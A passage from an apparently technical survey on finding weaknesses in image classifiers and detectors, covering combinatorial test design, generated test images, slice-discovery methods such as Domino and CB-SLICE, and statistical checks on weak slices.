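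A shifted test uses images that differ from the training data in a known way. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on photographs of similar places at night and in fog, rain and snow. The networks assigned a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. Photographs from another day also show different cars and people, so the weather or darkness may not explain all of any drop in accuracy.

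A contrastive test changes one thing in an image and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. A position sweep, which moves one object across the frame, is one example. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) applied contrastive tests to four open models that answer questions about photographs. It used 20 altered copies of each photograph, with blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast each applied at four strengths, and 20 altered copies of each question, with typing errors and similar changes that kept the meaning. On the 469 questions that all four models answered correctly before any changes, Qwen2.5-VL failed more often on altered photographs than on altered questions, by 1.88 percentage points, while LLaVA-1.5 failed more often on altered questions, by 1.13 points.

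Because a contrastive test follows individual images, it can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, the model may now get two images in every hundred wrong that it previously got right, or it may get seven such images wrong and five others right that it previously got wrong.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Some failures occur only when conditions are combined. A detector might find small pedestrians in clear weather and large ones in fog, but miss small pedestrians in fog. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as factors are added. Five factors with four values each give 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations, which would require 102,400 images at 100 per combination.

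Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set of conditions, called a covering array, that still contains every pair of values. For a pedestrian detector, these 16 conditions are enough:

| Test | Light | Weather | Size | Hidden share | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Large | None | Left |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Medium | Half | Top |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Small | Three-quarters | Center |
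| 4 | Day | Snow | Tiny | A quarter | Right |
| 5 | Dusk | Clear | Medium | A quarter | Center |
| 6 | Dusk | Rain | Large | Three-quarters | Right |
| 7 | Dusk | Fog | Tiny | Half | Left |
| 8 | Dusk | Snow | Small | None | Top |
| 9 | Lit night | Clear | Small | Half | Right |
| 10 | Lit night | Rain | Tiny | None | Center |
| 11 | Lit night | Fog | Large | A quarter | Top |
| 12 | Lit night | Snow | Medium | Three-quarters | Left |
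| 13 | Unlit night | Clear | Tiny | Three-quarters | Top |
| 14 | Unlit night | Rain | Small | A quarter | Left |
| 15 | Unlit night | Fog | Medium | None | Right |
| 16 | Unlit night | Snow | Large | Half | Center |

There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, so the array must contain 160 pairs. Each row contains 10 pairs, and no pair appears twice, so 16 rows contain all 160. Fewer rows would not be enough, because light and weather alone have 16 pairs of values and each row contains only one of them. At 100 images per row, the test needs 1,600 images.

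Arrays this compact exist only for some numbers of factors and values. Adding a sixth factor with four values, such as camera type, would require more than 16 rows. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the smallest size of a covering array is generally unknown.

### What a pairwise test can miss

Testing every pair of conditions can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. In the array above, the only test on a foggy, unlit night has a medium-sized pedestrian, so a detector that misses small pedestrians on such nights could pass all 16 tests. The five factors have 640 possible triples, and the array contains 160 of them, which leaves three-quarters untested. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests.

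The developer can't tell the cause from a failed row either, since any of its values or pairs of values could be responsible. The developer has to change the values one at a time to find out which ones matter.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied and that nearly all failures involved at most six, so it recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. The six-factor limit may not apply to neural networks. In ordinary software, a fault often depends on an explicit condition, such as an altitude of exactly zero. A neural network has few such conditions, and its accuracy often declines gradually as image quality drops.

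Wan and Wang measured how much single-change tests miss by combining every altered version of a photograph with every altered version of its question, which gave 400 combinations per question. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 40 single-change tests. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one combination on 29% of these questions and Qwen3-VL on 26%, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. When they reran the failed tests, about 95% or more of the affected questions failed again at least once, so random variation explains little of this result.

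They then checked how many of the affected questions a developer could find with 25 combined tests per question. Twenty-five is the smallest number of tests that covers every pair when the kind and strength of each change count as separate factors.

| How the 25 tests are chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
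| Where other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random tests but worse than starting with the strongest changes. However, testing only the strongest changes missed some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% failed at other strengths for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. One reason is that a stronger setting could put typing errors in different words instead of adding to the existing ones. Since every combination included a change to the text, a purely visual test might give different figures. The results of earlier models helped most, but collecting them from scratch takes a lot of resources.

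### Generating images for rare combinations

A test plan may call for scenes that are hard to find in any photo collection, such as a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, introduced PromptAttack, which generates such scenes. It has five steps:

1. Experts list the factors and their values. For minivans, Metzen and colleagues used four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colors, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which give 18,720 combinations.
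2. A program selects a covering array. Theirs covered every triple of values with 1,230 combinations, close to the minimum, since color, background and weather alone have 1,170 triples.
3. The program writes each combination into a sentence, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws 16 pictures from it.
4. The classifier under test gives each picture a probability of showing a minivan.
5. The program takes the median of the 16 probabilities and ranks the combinations from lowest to highest.

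The median keeps a few badly drawn pictures from dominating the result. The program can also rank combinations by the probability of a particular wrong answer, such as "snowplow".

An image generator may almost never produce some combinations of attributes unless the request names them. When Metzen and colleagues requested 40,000 pictures of "a car", at least one of 100 combinations of color, background and car type made up less than 0.01% of them. When they requested each combination in turn, every one made up more than 0.5%. They also planted known faults in a classifier of cars and trucks, and with 16 or more pictures per combination, the method ranked the faulty combination at or near the top. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than two later versions, apparently because it followed the descriptions more closely.

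Metzen and colleagues then tested five ImageNet classifiers on minivans. On rear views of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, VGG16 called 25% of the pictures snowplows, while the much newer ConvNeXt-B did so for 1%. A vision transformer recognized the minivan when only one factor changed, but it called 300 of 1,000 pictures snowplows when all the factors changed together. They suggest this happens because snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snow, and because a rear view hides the plow. The same description caused the most snowplow errors in three of the five networks, which suggests that their shared training images are a cause. The large differences in error rate suggest that the networks' design or training settings also matter.

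To check the result on real photographs, the researchers selected 16 that matched the description. ConvNeXt-B classified six of them as snowplows, and ResNet-50 and VGG16 each classified eight that way. The weakness therefore also occurs with real photographs, although ConvNeXt-B had made the error on only 1% of the generated pictures. Chance alone can't explain its much higher error rate on the photographs, but selecting them by hand may have favored difficult ones.

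In a second experiment, two sizes of the MLP-Mixer network classified pictures of people, generated from written descriptions, as either human or ape. For some descriptions, the error rate reached 25%. The descriptions with the worst results included many of old African men for the smaller network and many of young Arab women for the larger one. Both networks had trained on ImageNet-21k, so the difference must come from their size, their training settings or chance. Metzen and colleagues caution that the generator produced very similar pictures for one of these descriptions, so the weakness may affect a narrower group than the one described.

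Generated pictures can also cause false alarms. If the generator draws a pickup truck instead of a minivan, the test counts the classifier's correct answer, "pickup", as an error. Metzen and colleagues requested minivans with people in the background and often got pictures without people. Some scenes, such as a precise arrangement of objects, are hard to describe in a sentence.

### Labelling real images along chosen dimensions

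Gannamaneni and colleagues instead search existing test images, which first need a label for every factor. In their pedestrian tests, they cut each pedestrian out of the image and had CLIP choose the best-fitting description for each factor, such as "young" or "adult". A program called SliceLine then computed the error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranked the slices by the score

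$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\,\frac{\bar e(S)-\bar e(D)}{\bar e(D)}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}$$

Here D is the whole test set and α is 0.95. The first term raises the score of slices with high error rates, and the second lowers the score of small slices. For Faster R-CNN, which missed 5.7% of pedestrians overall, a slice with 14% of the pedestrians and an estimated error rate of 22% scores about 2.4. A slice with 34% of the pedestrians and an error rate of 13% scores about 1.1.

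Wrong labels can hide a weak slice. Suppose a classifier fails on 53% of people wearing hats and 2.5% of everyone else. If only 60% of the images labelled "hat" show a hat, the error rate in that group is just 33%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

$$e_{true}=\frac{q\,e_{yes}-(1-p)\,e_{no}}{p+q-1}$$

Here e_yes is the error rate among images with the label, and e_no is the error rate among images without it. The shares of these two groups that CLIP labelled correctly are p and q, respectively. In the example, p is 0.6, e_yes is 0.33 and e_no is about 0.03. If q is 0.99, the formula gives 53%, the true rate. When p + q is close to 1, the label carries almost no information about the attribute, so the program discards the slice.

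When no human labels were available, the researchers estimated p and q by checking 60 images per label themselves. The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, but the researchers found that this isn't always true. For example, a pedestrian in deep shadow could cause both models to make mistakes.

They tested the method on the celebrity portraits, which have human labels for comparison. Its seven highest-ranked slices all involved hats and included the six that ranked highest with human labels. For women wearing hats, the error rate was 38% with CLIP's labels, 61% after correction and 69% with human labels. The correction can overshoot. For people with a hat and no beard, it gave an error rate of 69%, compared with 51% with human labels. In simulated data with many wrong labels, the method found most of the weak slices but raised more false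 alarms than a search without the correction, which found only a few.

They then tested three models on pedestrians in street and railway scenes. The overall error rates below follow from the gaps they report.

| Model | Test images | Overall error rate | Weakest of the top five slices | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100k, street scenes | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22% |
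| SETR | Cityscapes, street scenes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10% |
| Panoptic-FCN | RailSem19, railway scenes | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

The Faster R-CNN estimate is unreliable because only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones were correct. This makes p + q − 1 equal to 0.19, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error. With 60 images checked per label, the true value of p + q − 1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36. All five of this model's weakest slices include the inaccurate "not blurry" label, so it is doubtful that the detector misses sharply visible pedestrians more often. The occlusion labels came with the dataset and are more trustworthy.

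The SETR estimate is more reliable, because p + q − 1 is 0.50 for skin color and the slice contains 690 pedestrians. Many Cityscapes scenes are rather gray, so low contrast may contribute to the errors. For the railway model, the reported gap between the slice and the average implies an error rate of about 110%, which suggests that the correction was too large and the program capped the result at 100%.

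For all of these tests, Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who appeared small in the image, because neither CLIP nor a person could label them reliably and because size would have dominated the search.

### Comparing sources of test images

Developers can photograph the conditions they need, degrade existing photographs, render scenes in a simulator or use an image generator. Each has different strengths:

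| Source | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | High, since people must find or take them and label them | Poor for rare combinations | Highest |
| Corrupted photographs | Very low, since the existing labels still apply | Only changes that a formula can imitate | Good for some corruptions, poor for others |
| Simulated scenes | High at first, then low per image, with automatic labels | Any scene the simulator can render, with exact control of position and distance | Surfaces and lighting may look artificial |
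| Generated pictures | Low, though someone should check them | Most scenes that a sentence can describe | Often convincing, but may not match the description |

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether artificially corrupted images can substitute for photographs taken in bad conditions. They compared each network's score on such photographs with its average score across 15 artificial corruptions of Cityscapes images, and found a correlation of 0.76. They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute, so researchers don't need to collect photographs in bad weather.

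Artificial corruptions predict performance in some real conditions much better than in others. The correlation between scores in artificial and real snow was 0.87, but only 0.35 for fog, so scores in artificial fog explained about 12% of the variation in real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better, at 0.68. The correlation between the brightness corruption and real night scenes was 0.27, which is unsurprising because that corruption makes images lighter. A developer choosing a network for foggy roads or night driving therefore needs to test it on real photographs of those conditions.

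A simulator can vary conditions continuously as well as in steps. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes a driving test that uses a covering array for settings with a few fixed values and an automated search for failures over continuous settings. It notes that developers usually combine covering arrays with other tests, such as random ones, because a fault may appear only when more factors combine than the array covers.

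To save money, a developer can test many combinations of conditions on cheap images, such as generated ones, and then collect real photographs of the combinations on which the model did worst. The cheap images may not reveal every weakness, and generated images of minivans nearly failed to reveal one in ConvNeXt-B. Some of the real photographs should therefore show combinations that the model passed in the first test.

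### Adversarial attacks as worst-case tests

A test plan covers a limited number of conditions, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the most damaging change of an allowed size. If an attack reduces a network's accuracy to 20%, the worst-case accuracy is at most 20%, and a stronger attack might reduce accuracy further. A weak attack can therefore make a network seem more robust than it is, as the one-step attack on DARTS did.

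Adversarial attacks can reveal that a network depends on fine details that no list of weather conditions would cover, but they can't replace tests of ordinary conditions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack typically adds fine noise with no visible meaning, while fog or blur changes the structure of the whole image.

Developers can also search for the worst case among conditions that people can describe. PromptAttack does this by looking for the most damaging description instead of the most damaging pixels. Developers can then photograph scenes that match the description and add them to the training set.

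### Scores on the standard benchmarks

The summary score for ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error, compares a network's errors with AlexNet's:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{AlexNet}_{c,s}}$$

E is the error rate for corruption c at severity s. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Yang and colleagues report this score for ImageNet-C and two newer benchmarks. ImageNet-C̄ uses a different set of corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC varies its corruptions with scene depth, for example by making distant objects foggier.

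| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, standard | 71.4% | 86.2 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| MobileNetV2, modern | 72.1% | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Modern training, with stronger data augmentation and better optimization, lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C by 10.2 points but MobileNetV2's by only 0.1. The benefit of a training recipe can therefore depend heavily on the architecture. Yang and colleagues' method favors internal features that stay stable when an image is corrupted. Added to modern training, it lowered error by a further 5.0 points for ResNet-50 and 7.6 for MobileNetV2. It also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.2 points and slightly raised MobileNetV2's.

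Even ConvNeXt-Base still made more than half as many errors as AlexNet, a network from 2012.

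## How can weaknesses that nobody has named be found?

Slice discovery programs don't need developers to list the kinds of images to test, and few developers would think of listing car interiors or suitcases that won't close. Most of these programs use embeddings, because similar images usually have similar embeddings. If the images a model gets wrong have similar embeddings, they may share a property that causes the errors. Someone then has to look at the images to identify that property.

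### Searching for a region of high loss

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search the embeddings in a network's last hidden layer for a ball-shaped region where the average loss is high. Each image i has an embedding x_i, a loss ℓ_i and a weight k_i that depends on its distance from the ball's center μ:

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\,\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\;0\big)$$

A larger τ makes the ball smaller. If τ is 0.25, an image at the center has a weight of 1, an image at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and images at distance 2 or more have no weight. The program adjusts μ and τ to solve

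$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i k_i\ge S$$

The fraction is the weighted average loss inside the ball. The minimum total weight S keeps the ball from shrinking onto the single image with the highest loss. The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. To find another weakness, the program lowers the losses of the images it has already found and searches again.

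The user has to choose S, which controls how many images a ball contains. Balls with about 0.1% of the images were too small to show a common property, and balls with about 10% included too many images that the model handled well. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% for vision models.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to label the gender of faces in FairFace, a collection of portraits, then ran a search five times for groups of images on which the model did poorly. The search found faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. It used no labels for any of these properties. FairFace has labels for age and race but not for profile views or shadows, so a check of the labelled groups would have missed those two weaknesses. The images with the highest individual losses formed no clear pattern.

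To test the program on errors they had created themselves, the researchers took 3,000 ImageNet images in ten broad classes, such as "dog", and gave random labels to all 50 images of one subclass, such as Chihuahuas. They then used the program to search for the resulting errors, and repeated this 600 times. The F1 score, which is high only if the program finds most of the subclass and little else, was typically around 0.7 out of 1. Ordinary clustering sometimes did as well but often did much worse.

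This test was easy in one respect, because the network had not caused the errors and so its embeddings could still separate Chihuahuas from other dogs. If a network fails because it can't tell two kinds of image apart, its embeddings may not help find the problem.

### Using another network's embeddings

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take the embeddings from CLIP instead of the model under test. Domino sorts the images into groups by maximizing

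$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here P(S_j) is the share of images in group j, and z_i is the embedding of image i. The method assumes that the embeddings in a group follow a bell curve around the group's center. The last two factors are the probabilities of the image's true label y_i and predicted label ŷ_i within the group. If γ is 0, only the embeddings matter. With a higher γ, the method favors groups whose images have the same kind of error.

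Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of the images in each are cars. The model predicts "not a car" for 80% of the images in the first group and 5% in the second. If a misclassified car image lies equally close to the centers of both groups, then with γ = 1 it is 16 times as likely to belong to the first group.

Because CLIP can also embed text, Domino can suggest a description. From thousands of candidate phrases, it picks the phrase t with the highest value of

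$$z_t\cdot(\bar z_{slice}-\bar z_{class})$$

where z_t is the phrase's embedding, and the other two terms are the average embeddings of the slice and of its most common class. Subtracting the class average removes what all cars have in common and leaves what distinguishes, for example, car interiors.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases with known weaknesses, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weak slices were rare in the training data, had many wrong labels or lacked a misleading cue that the model relied on. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did well on the necktie classifier, which was trained on portraits in which ties and glasses mostly occurred together. The ten highest-ranked images in one of its groups all showed people with glasses and no tie.

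The choice of embedding made a large difference to precision at 10, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. On photographs, CLIP's embeddings beat the trained classifier's own by nearly 15 points. BiT, which learned from images without text, did as well as CLIP on these classifiers, so the gain seems to come from using a network other than the classifier. However, CLIP beat BiT by 9 points when the researchers simulated a classifier's errors instead of training one.

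The classifier's own embeddings were much more competitive when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, because it had to represent the cue in order to use it. On slices of this kind in photographs, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that sorted images by their true and predicted labels.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also report that Domino beat Spotlight, but d'Eon and colleagues say those results don't match their own experience and suspect that a low learning rate made Spotlight perform worse.

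### Searching by object

Whole-image embeddings are a poor fit for detectors, which can fail on a single object in an image. For example, a detector may miss one of 20 cars in a street scene because a pole is in front of that car. *Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by describing each object's surroundings.

VCR uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts, to cut every image into segments. It embeds the segments and clusters them into "visual concepts" such as "pole", "wheel" or "clouds". It then builds a table with one row for each pair of predicted and true boxes. The columns record how many segments of each concept overlap or lie near the boxes, along with properties such as the box's size, shape and position. A search program then looks for combinations of column values with unusually high error. A combination can include the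 absence of a concept, since a detector that relies on wheels may fail on a car whose wheels are hidden.

Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (*VCR*, 2025) tested the method on 1,713 planted weaknesses in three datasets. They created each weakness by shifting the boxes that Faster R-CNN predicted for one kind of object, defined by its size, shape, color or setting. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, VCR's precision at 10 was 0.79 for setting, 0.77 for size, 0.74 for shape and 0.41 for color.

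Across the three datasets, VCR beat Domino by 0.26 to 0.47 on weaknesses related to size and shape. This is expected, since VCR's table has columns for both, while an embedding of a cropped object contains little information about either. On weaknesses related to setting, VCR's lead was only 0.008 on COCO but 0.17 on driving scenes. VCR's main advantage therefore seems to be the extra information in its table.

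Six machine learning practitioners also tried VCR on unaltered predictions. In the demonstration, they saw at once that the worst slice for cars involved poles, where the average overlap between predicted and true boxes was 0.22 lower than in the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues warn that a concept can occur near errors by coincidence, so an expert has to check each pattern.

Some weaknesses are hard to express as a combination of concepts. For example, "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't make clear whether the person is hiding the bicycle or the bicycle is hiding the person. *SliceLens* (2025), an earlier version of *GH-ESD*, adds that clusters of cropped objects may have no clear connection with the model's errors.

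*GH-ESD* first uses a language model to propose conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". The language model draws on general knowledge and descriptions of objects in the dataset. A vision-language model then judges whether each object meets the condition. The softmax function turns its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a matching score c between 0 and 1.

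The method keeps a condition if errors become more likely as c increases within some range above 0.5. It kept dumpsters that look like trucks but rejected "very distant cars", for which the trend was inconsistent. The test uses the steepest slope among many small sets of objects, and a slope can be steep by chance, but a stricter version that requires a statistically significant rank correlation worked about equally well.

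For the GH-ESD benchmark, three computer vision specialists studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 weaknesses. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the strongest baseline. HiBug2 gives each object descriptive tags and searches for combinations with many errors. It produced 3,666 candidate slices, 36% of them relevant to a known weakness. GH-ESD produced 102, 74% of them relevant, and a developer can read that many descriptions in an afternoon. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relevance, and the same model had proposed GH-ESD's conditions.

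The benchmark also lacks the scattered errors that can mislead a search on a real test set, because its creators replaced every prediction outside the defined weaknesses with the correct answer.

Conditions drawn only from general knowledge had a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn only from the dataset. Much of the method's success thus came from conditions that a language model could name without seeing the images, and for those the method works rather like an automatically written test plan.

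### Explaining what the model got wrong

A description of a slice doesn't necessarily explain its errors, particularly if a separate model wrote it. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then computes the class from those predictions alone. For every misclassified image, CB-SLICE measures how much each concept affects the answer:

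$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here ĉ_i is the predicted probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is the set of class probabilities. ŷ with c_i = 0 and ŷ with c_i = 1 are the class probabilities the model predicts when the concept is set to absent or present. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE selects the concepts with the highest average scores for each class and clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts.

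The table gives precision at 10 for concept bottleneck models with both stages trained together. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and the digit task is to add two handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
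| Sum of two digits | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE's lead over Domino on MetaShift is about the size of the variation between runs, but its other leads are larger. Precision at 10 also covers only ten images from each group. On Waterbirds, 24% of all the images in Domino's matched groups belonged to the known weakness, compared with 76% for CB-SLICE.

Spotlight scores very low here, although it did better on the mislabelled subclasses. Misleading cues cause most of the weaknesses in this table, and d'Eon and colleagues had warned that Spotlight might behave differently on weaknesses of this kind. A network that classifies birds by their background mostly represents backgrounds, so its embeddings may not separate the types of bird.

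CB-SLICE can distinguish two causes of error. The first is a wrongly predicted concept. In one Waterbirds slice, the model predicted the wrong size for land birds photographed on lakes. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the dataset are water birds, so this mistake pushed the model toward the wrong class. The background alone can't explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. The second cause is a rare combination of concepts. In these slices, the model predicts every important concept correctly, but the combination, such as a blond man without a big nose, is rare in the training data. More examples of the combination might help.

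The method requires concept labels for the training images, and the Waterbirds model used 112 labels just for bird parts. It also can't analyze an ordinary ResNet directly. A developer could train a concept bottleneck model on the same images, but that model might have different weaknesses, as even two copies of the same network can.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) takes a more experimental approach that works with any model that scores images. An agent, which is a language model with access to image tools, guesses which attributes raise the vision model's score for an object, then generates and edits pictures to test its guesses. Once it settles on an explanation, it generates ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. If the scores of the two sets don't differ enough, it revises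 the explanation, usually reaching a satisfactory one within two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3.

The researchers built 130 models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. They used GPT-4 to compare the agent's descriptions of these dependencies with those of three methods that lacked the self-check. GPT-4 rated the agent's descriptions closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

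The self-check helped more when a model depended on two attributes together. The agent found both attributes in four out of five such models, while a similar agent without the check found both in none of them. When either of two attributes was enough to raise the score, the agent found both in one of five models, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one running on a current model would probably do better.

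Li and colleagues also tested widely used models and found that the detector YOLOv8 gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk, and that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers. But a lower score isn't necessarily an error. To learn whether the crosswalk matters for safety, a developer would have to measure how many pedestrians the detector misses without one.

### Where people misread the results

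Most of these programs leave the final step to a person, who has to turn a group of pictures into a claim about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize objects in COCO photographs and produced 40 slices of images, 20 with Domino and 20 with PlaneSpot, another program that clusters errors. As a baseline, they added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors.

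Each participant saw 20 images from each of 12 slices or sets and described a kind of image on which the model did badly. To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

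| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Participants found the slices from both programs easier to describe than the random errors, but only Domino significantly improved the accuracy of their descriptions. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

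Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs select images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes, including 30 of the 100 giraffes behind fences. A program could return 20 of those 30 missed giraffes, and anyone looking at them would think the fences caused the errors, although the model misses giraffes just as often without fences. Seeing the 70 giraffes behind fences that the model detected would correct the mistake. Several participants asked to see more images, and Johnson and colleagues recommend that programs look for examples that contradict a description.

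People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from the two programs and all different for 30%. One of the clear cases was broccoli on pizza.

The participants needed no special knowledge to recognize broccoli or giraffes, but medical images are harder to interpret. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on chest X-rays, they recognized images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but they lacked the radiology training to interpret the other groups.

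### What a search can miss

Clustering errors cannot reveal a weakness in snow if the test images contain no snow. *GH-ESD* acknowledges this limit, which also affects conditions that are present but rare. Its method proposed "cars occluded severely by trees" as a possible weakness, but there were too few examples to reach a conclusion. An agent that generates images can go beyond the test set, but only to scenes that it proposes and its image generator can draw. Li and colleagues' agent did worse with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that favored men, perhaps because its language model was more likely to predict the opposite.

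A search can also fail because the embedding leaves out the property that the errors share. CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to some pairs of pictures that differ only in which way a dog faces. If a model failed on dogs facing left, the pictures it got wrong would be mixed with the ones it got right in CLIP's embedding space, and Domino would probably find no cluster of errors.

Weaknesses caused by a network's architecture are especially easy to miss in this way. If uneven padding makes a detector miss traffic lights in a band near the top of the frame, the missed lights look the same as the detected ones, so embeddings of the cropped lights would not separate them. VCR could find the band because its table includes each box's position. None of these methods records where an object falls on the network's internal grid, so they would miss errors that appear and disappear as an object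 moves by one pixel. A position sweep is a better test for both the band and the one-pixel errors.

Embeddings can have social biases too. Eyuboglu and colleagues ask whether CLIP, which learned from web data, makes weaknesses affecting some underrepresented groups harder to find. In one example from Konforti and colleagues, the phrases Domino used to describe a slice of misclassified women included "man".

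Very small slices are hard to find even with a suitable embedding. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images and a model fails on 60% of a slice with 20 images but only 5% of the rest. A ball containing 2% of the test set would hold 200 images. If it included the whole slice, it would contain 12 errors from the slice and about 9 from the other 180 images, for an error rate of 10.5%. A larger region of moderately difficult images could easily score higher. Making the ball smaller would help but would also produce more groups of unrelated errors. VCR has a similar limit for small objects because it discards any segment that covers less than 1% of the image, so a thin wire in front of a car would never become a concept.

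The GH-ESD benchmark compensates for the shortage of errors by pooling those of several models. Pooling makes shared weaknesses easier to see, but it can hide a weakness that only one network has. To find failures caused by a particular design, developers should also search each network's errors separately.

d'Eon and colleagues caution that their method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that a model has none. The same is true of the other methods. When a search does find something, the developer still has to confirm it on new images.

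## How can one tell that a weakness is real and that the design caused it?

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate overall, but a search turns up a slice of 100 images on which it is 80% accurate. Before redesigning the network, a developer should check that the model really does worse on images of this kind, and then that the design is the reason.

### Testing one slice

If the slice were no harder than the rest of the test set, each of its images would have a 10% chance of producing an error. The chance of 20 or more errors would then be

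$$p=\sum_{k=20}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k}\approx 0.002$$

This is an exact one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing is wrong with the slice. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes an automated search for weak slices, uses a slightly different test. It treats the slice as a random draw from the test set and computes the chance of drawing so few correctly classified items. For a test set of N items, K of them correct, and a slice of n items, k of them correct, the p-value is

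$$p=\sum_{x=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The two tests give nearly the same result when the slice is a small part of the test set. For a large slice, the second test is better because it accounts for the slice's own contribution to the overall accuracy.

### Searching many slices

A p-value of 0.002 is strong evidence of a weakness if the developer chose the slice in advance, but much weaker evidence if a program tried 200 slices and reported the worst. Even if the model had no weakness, at least one of 200 independent slices would look this bad about a third of the time.

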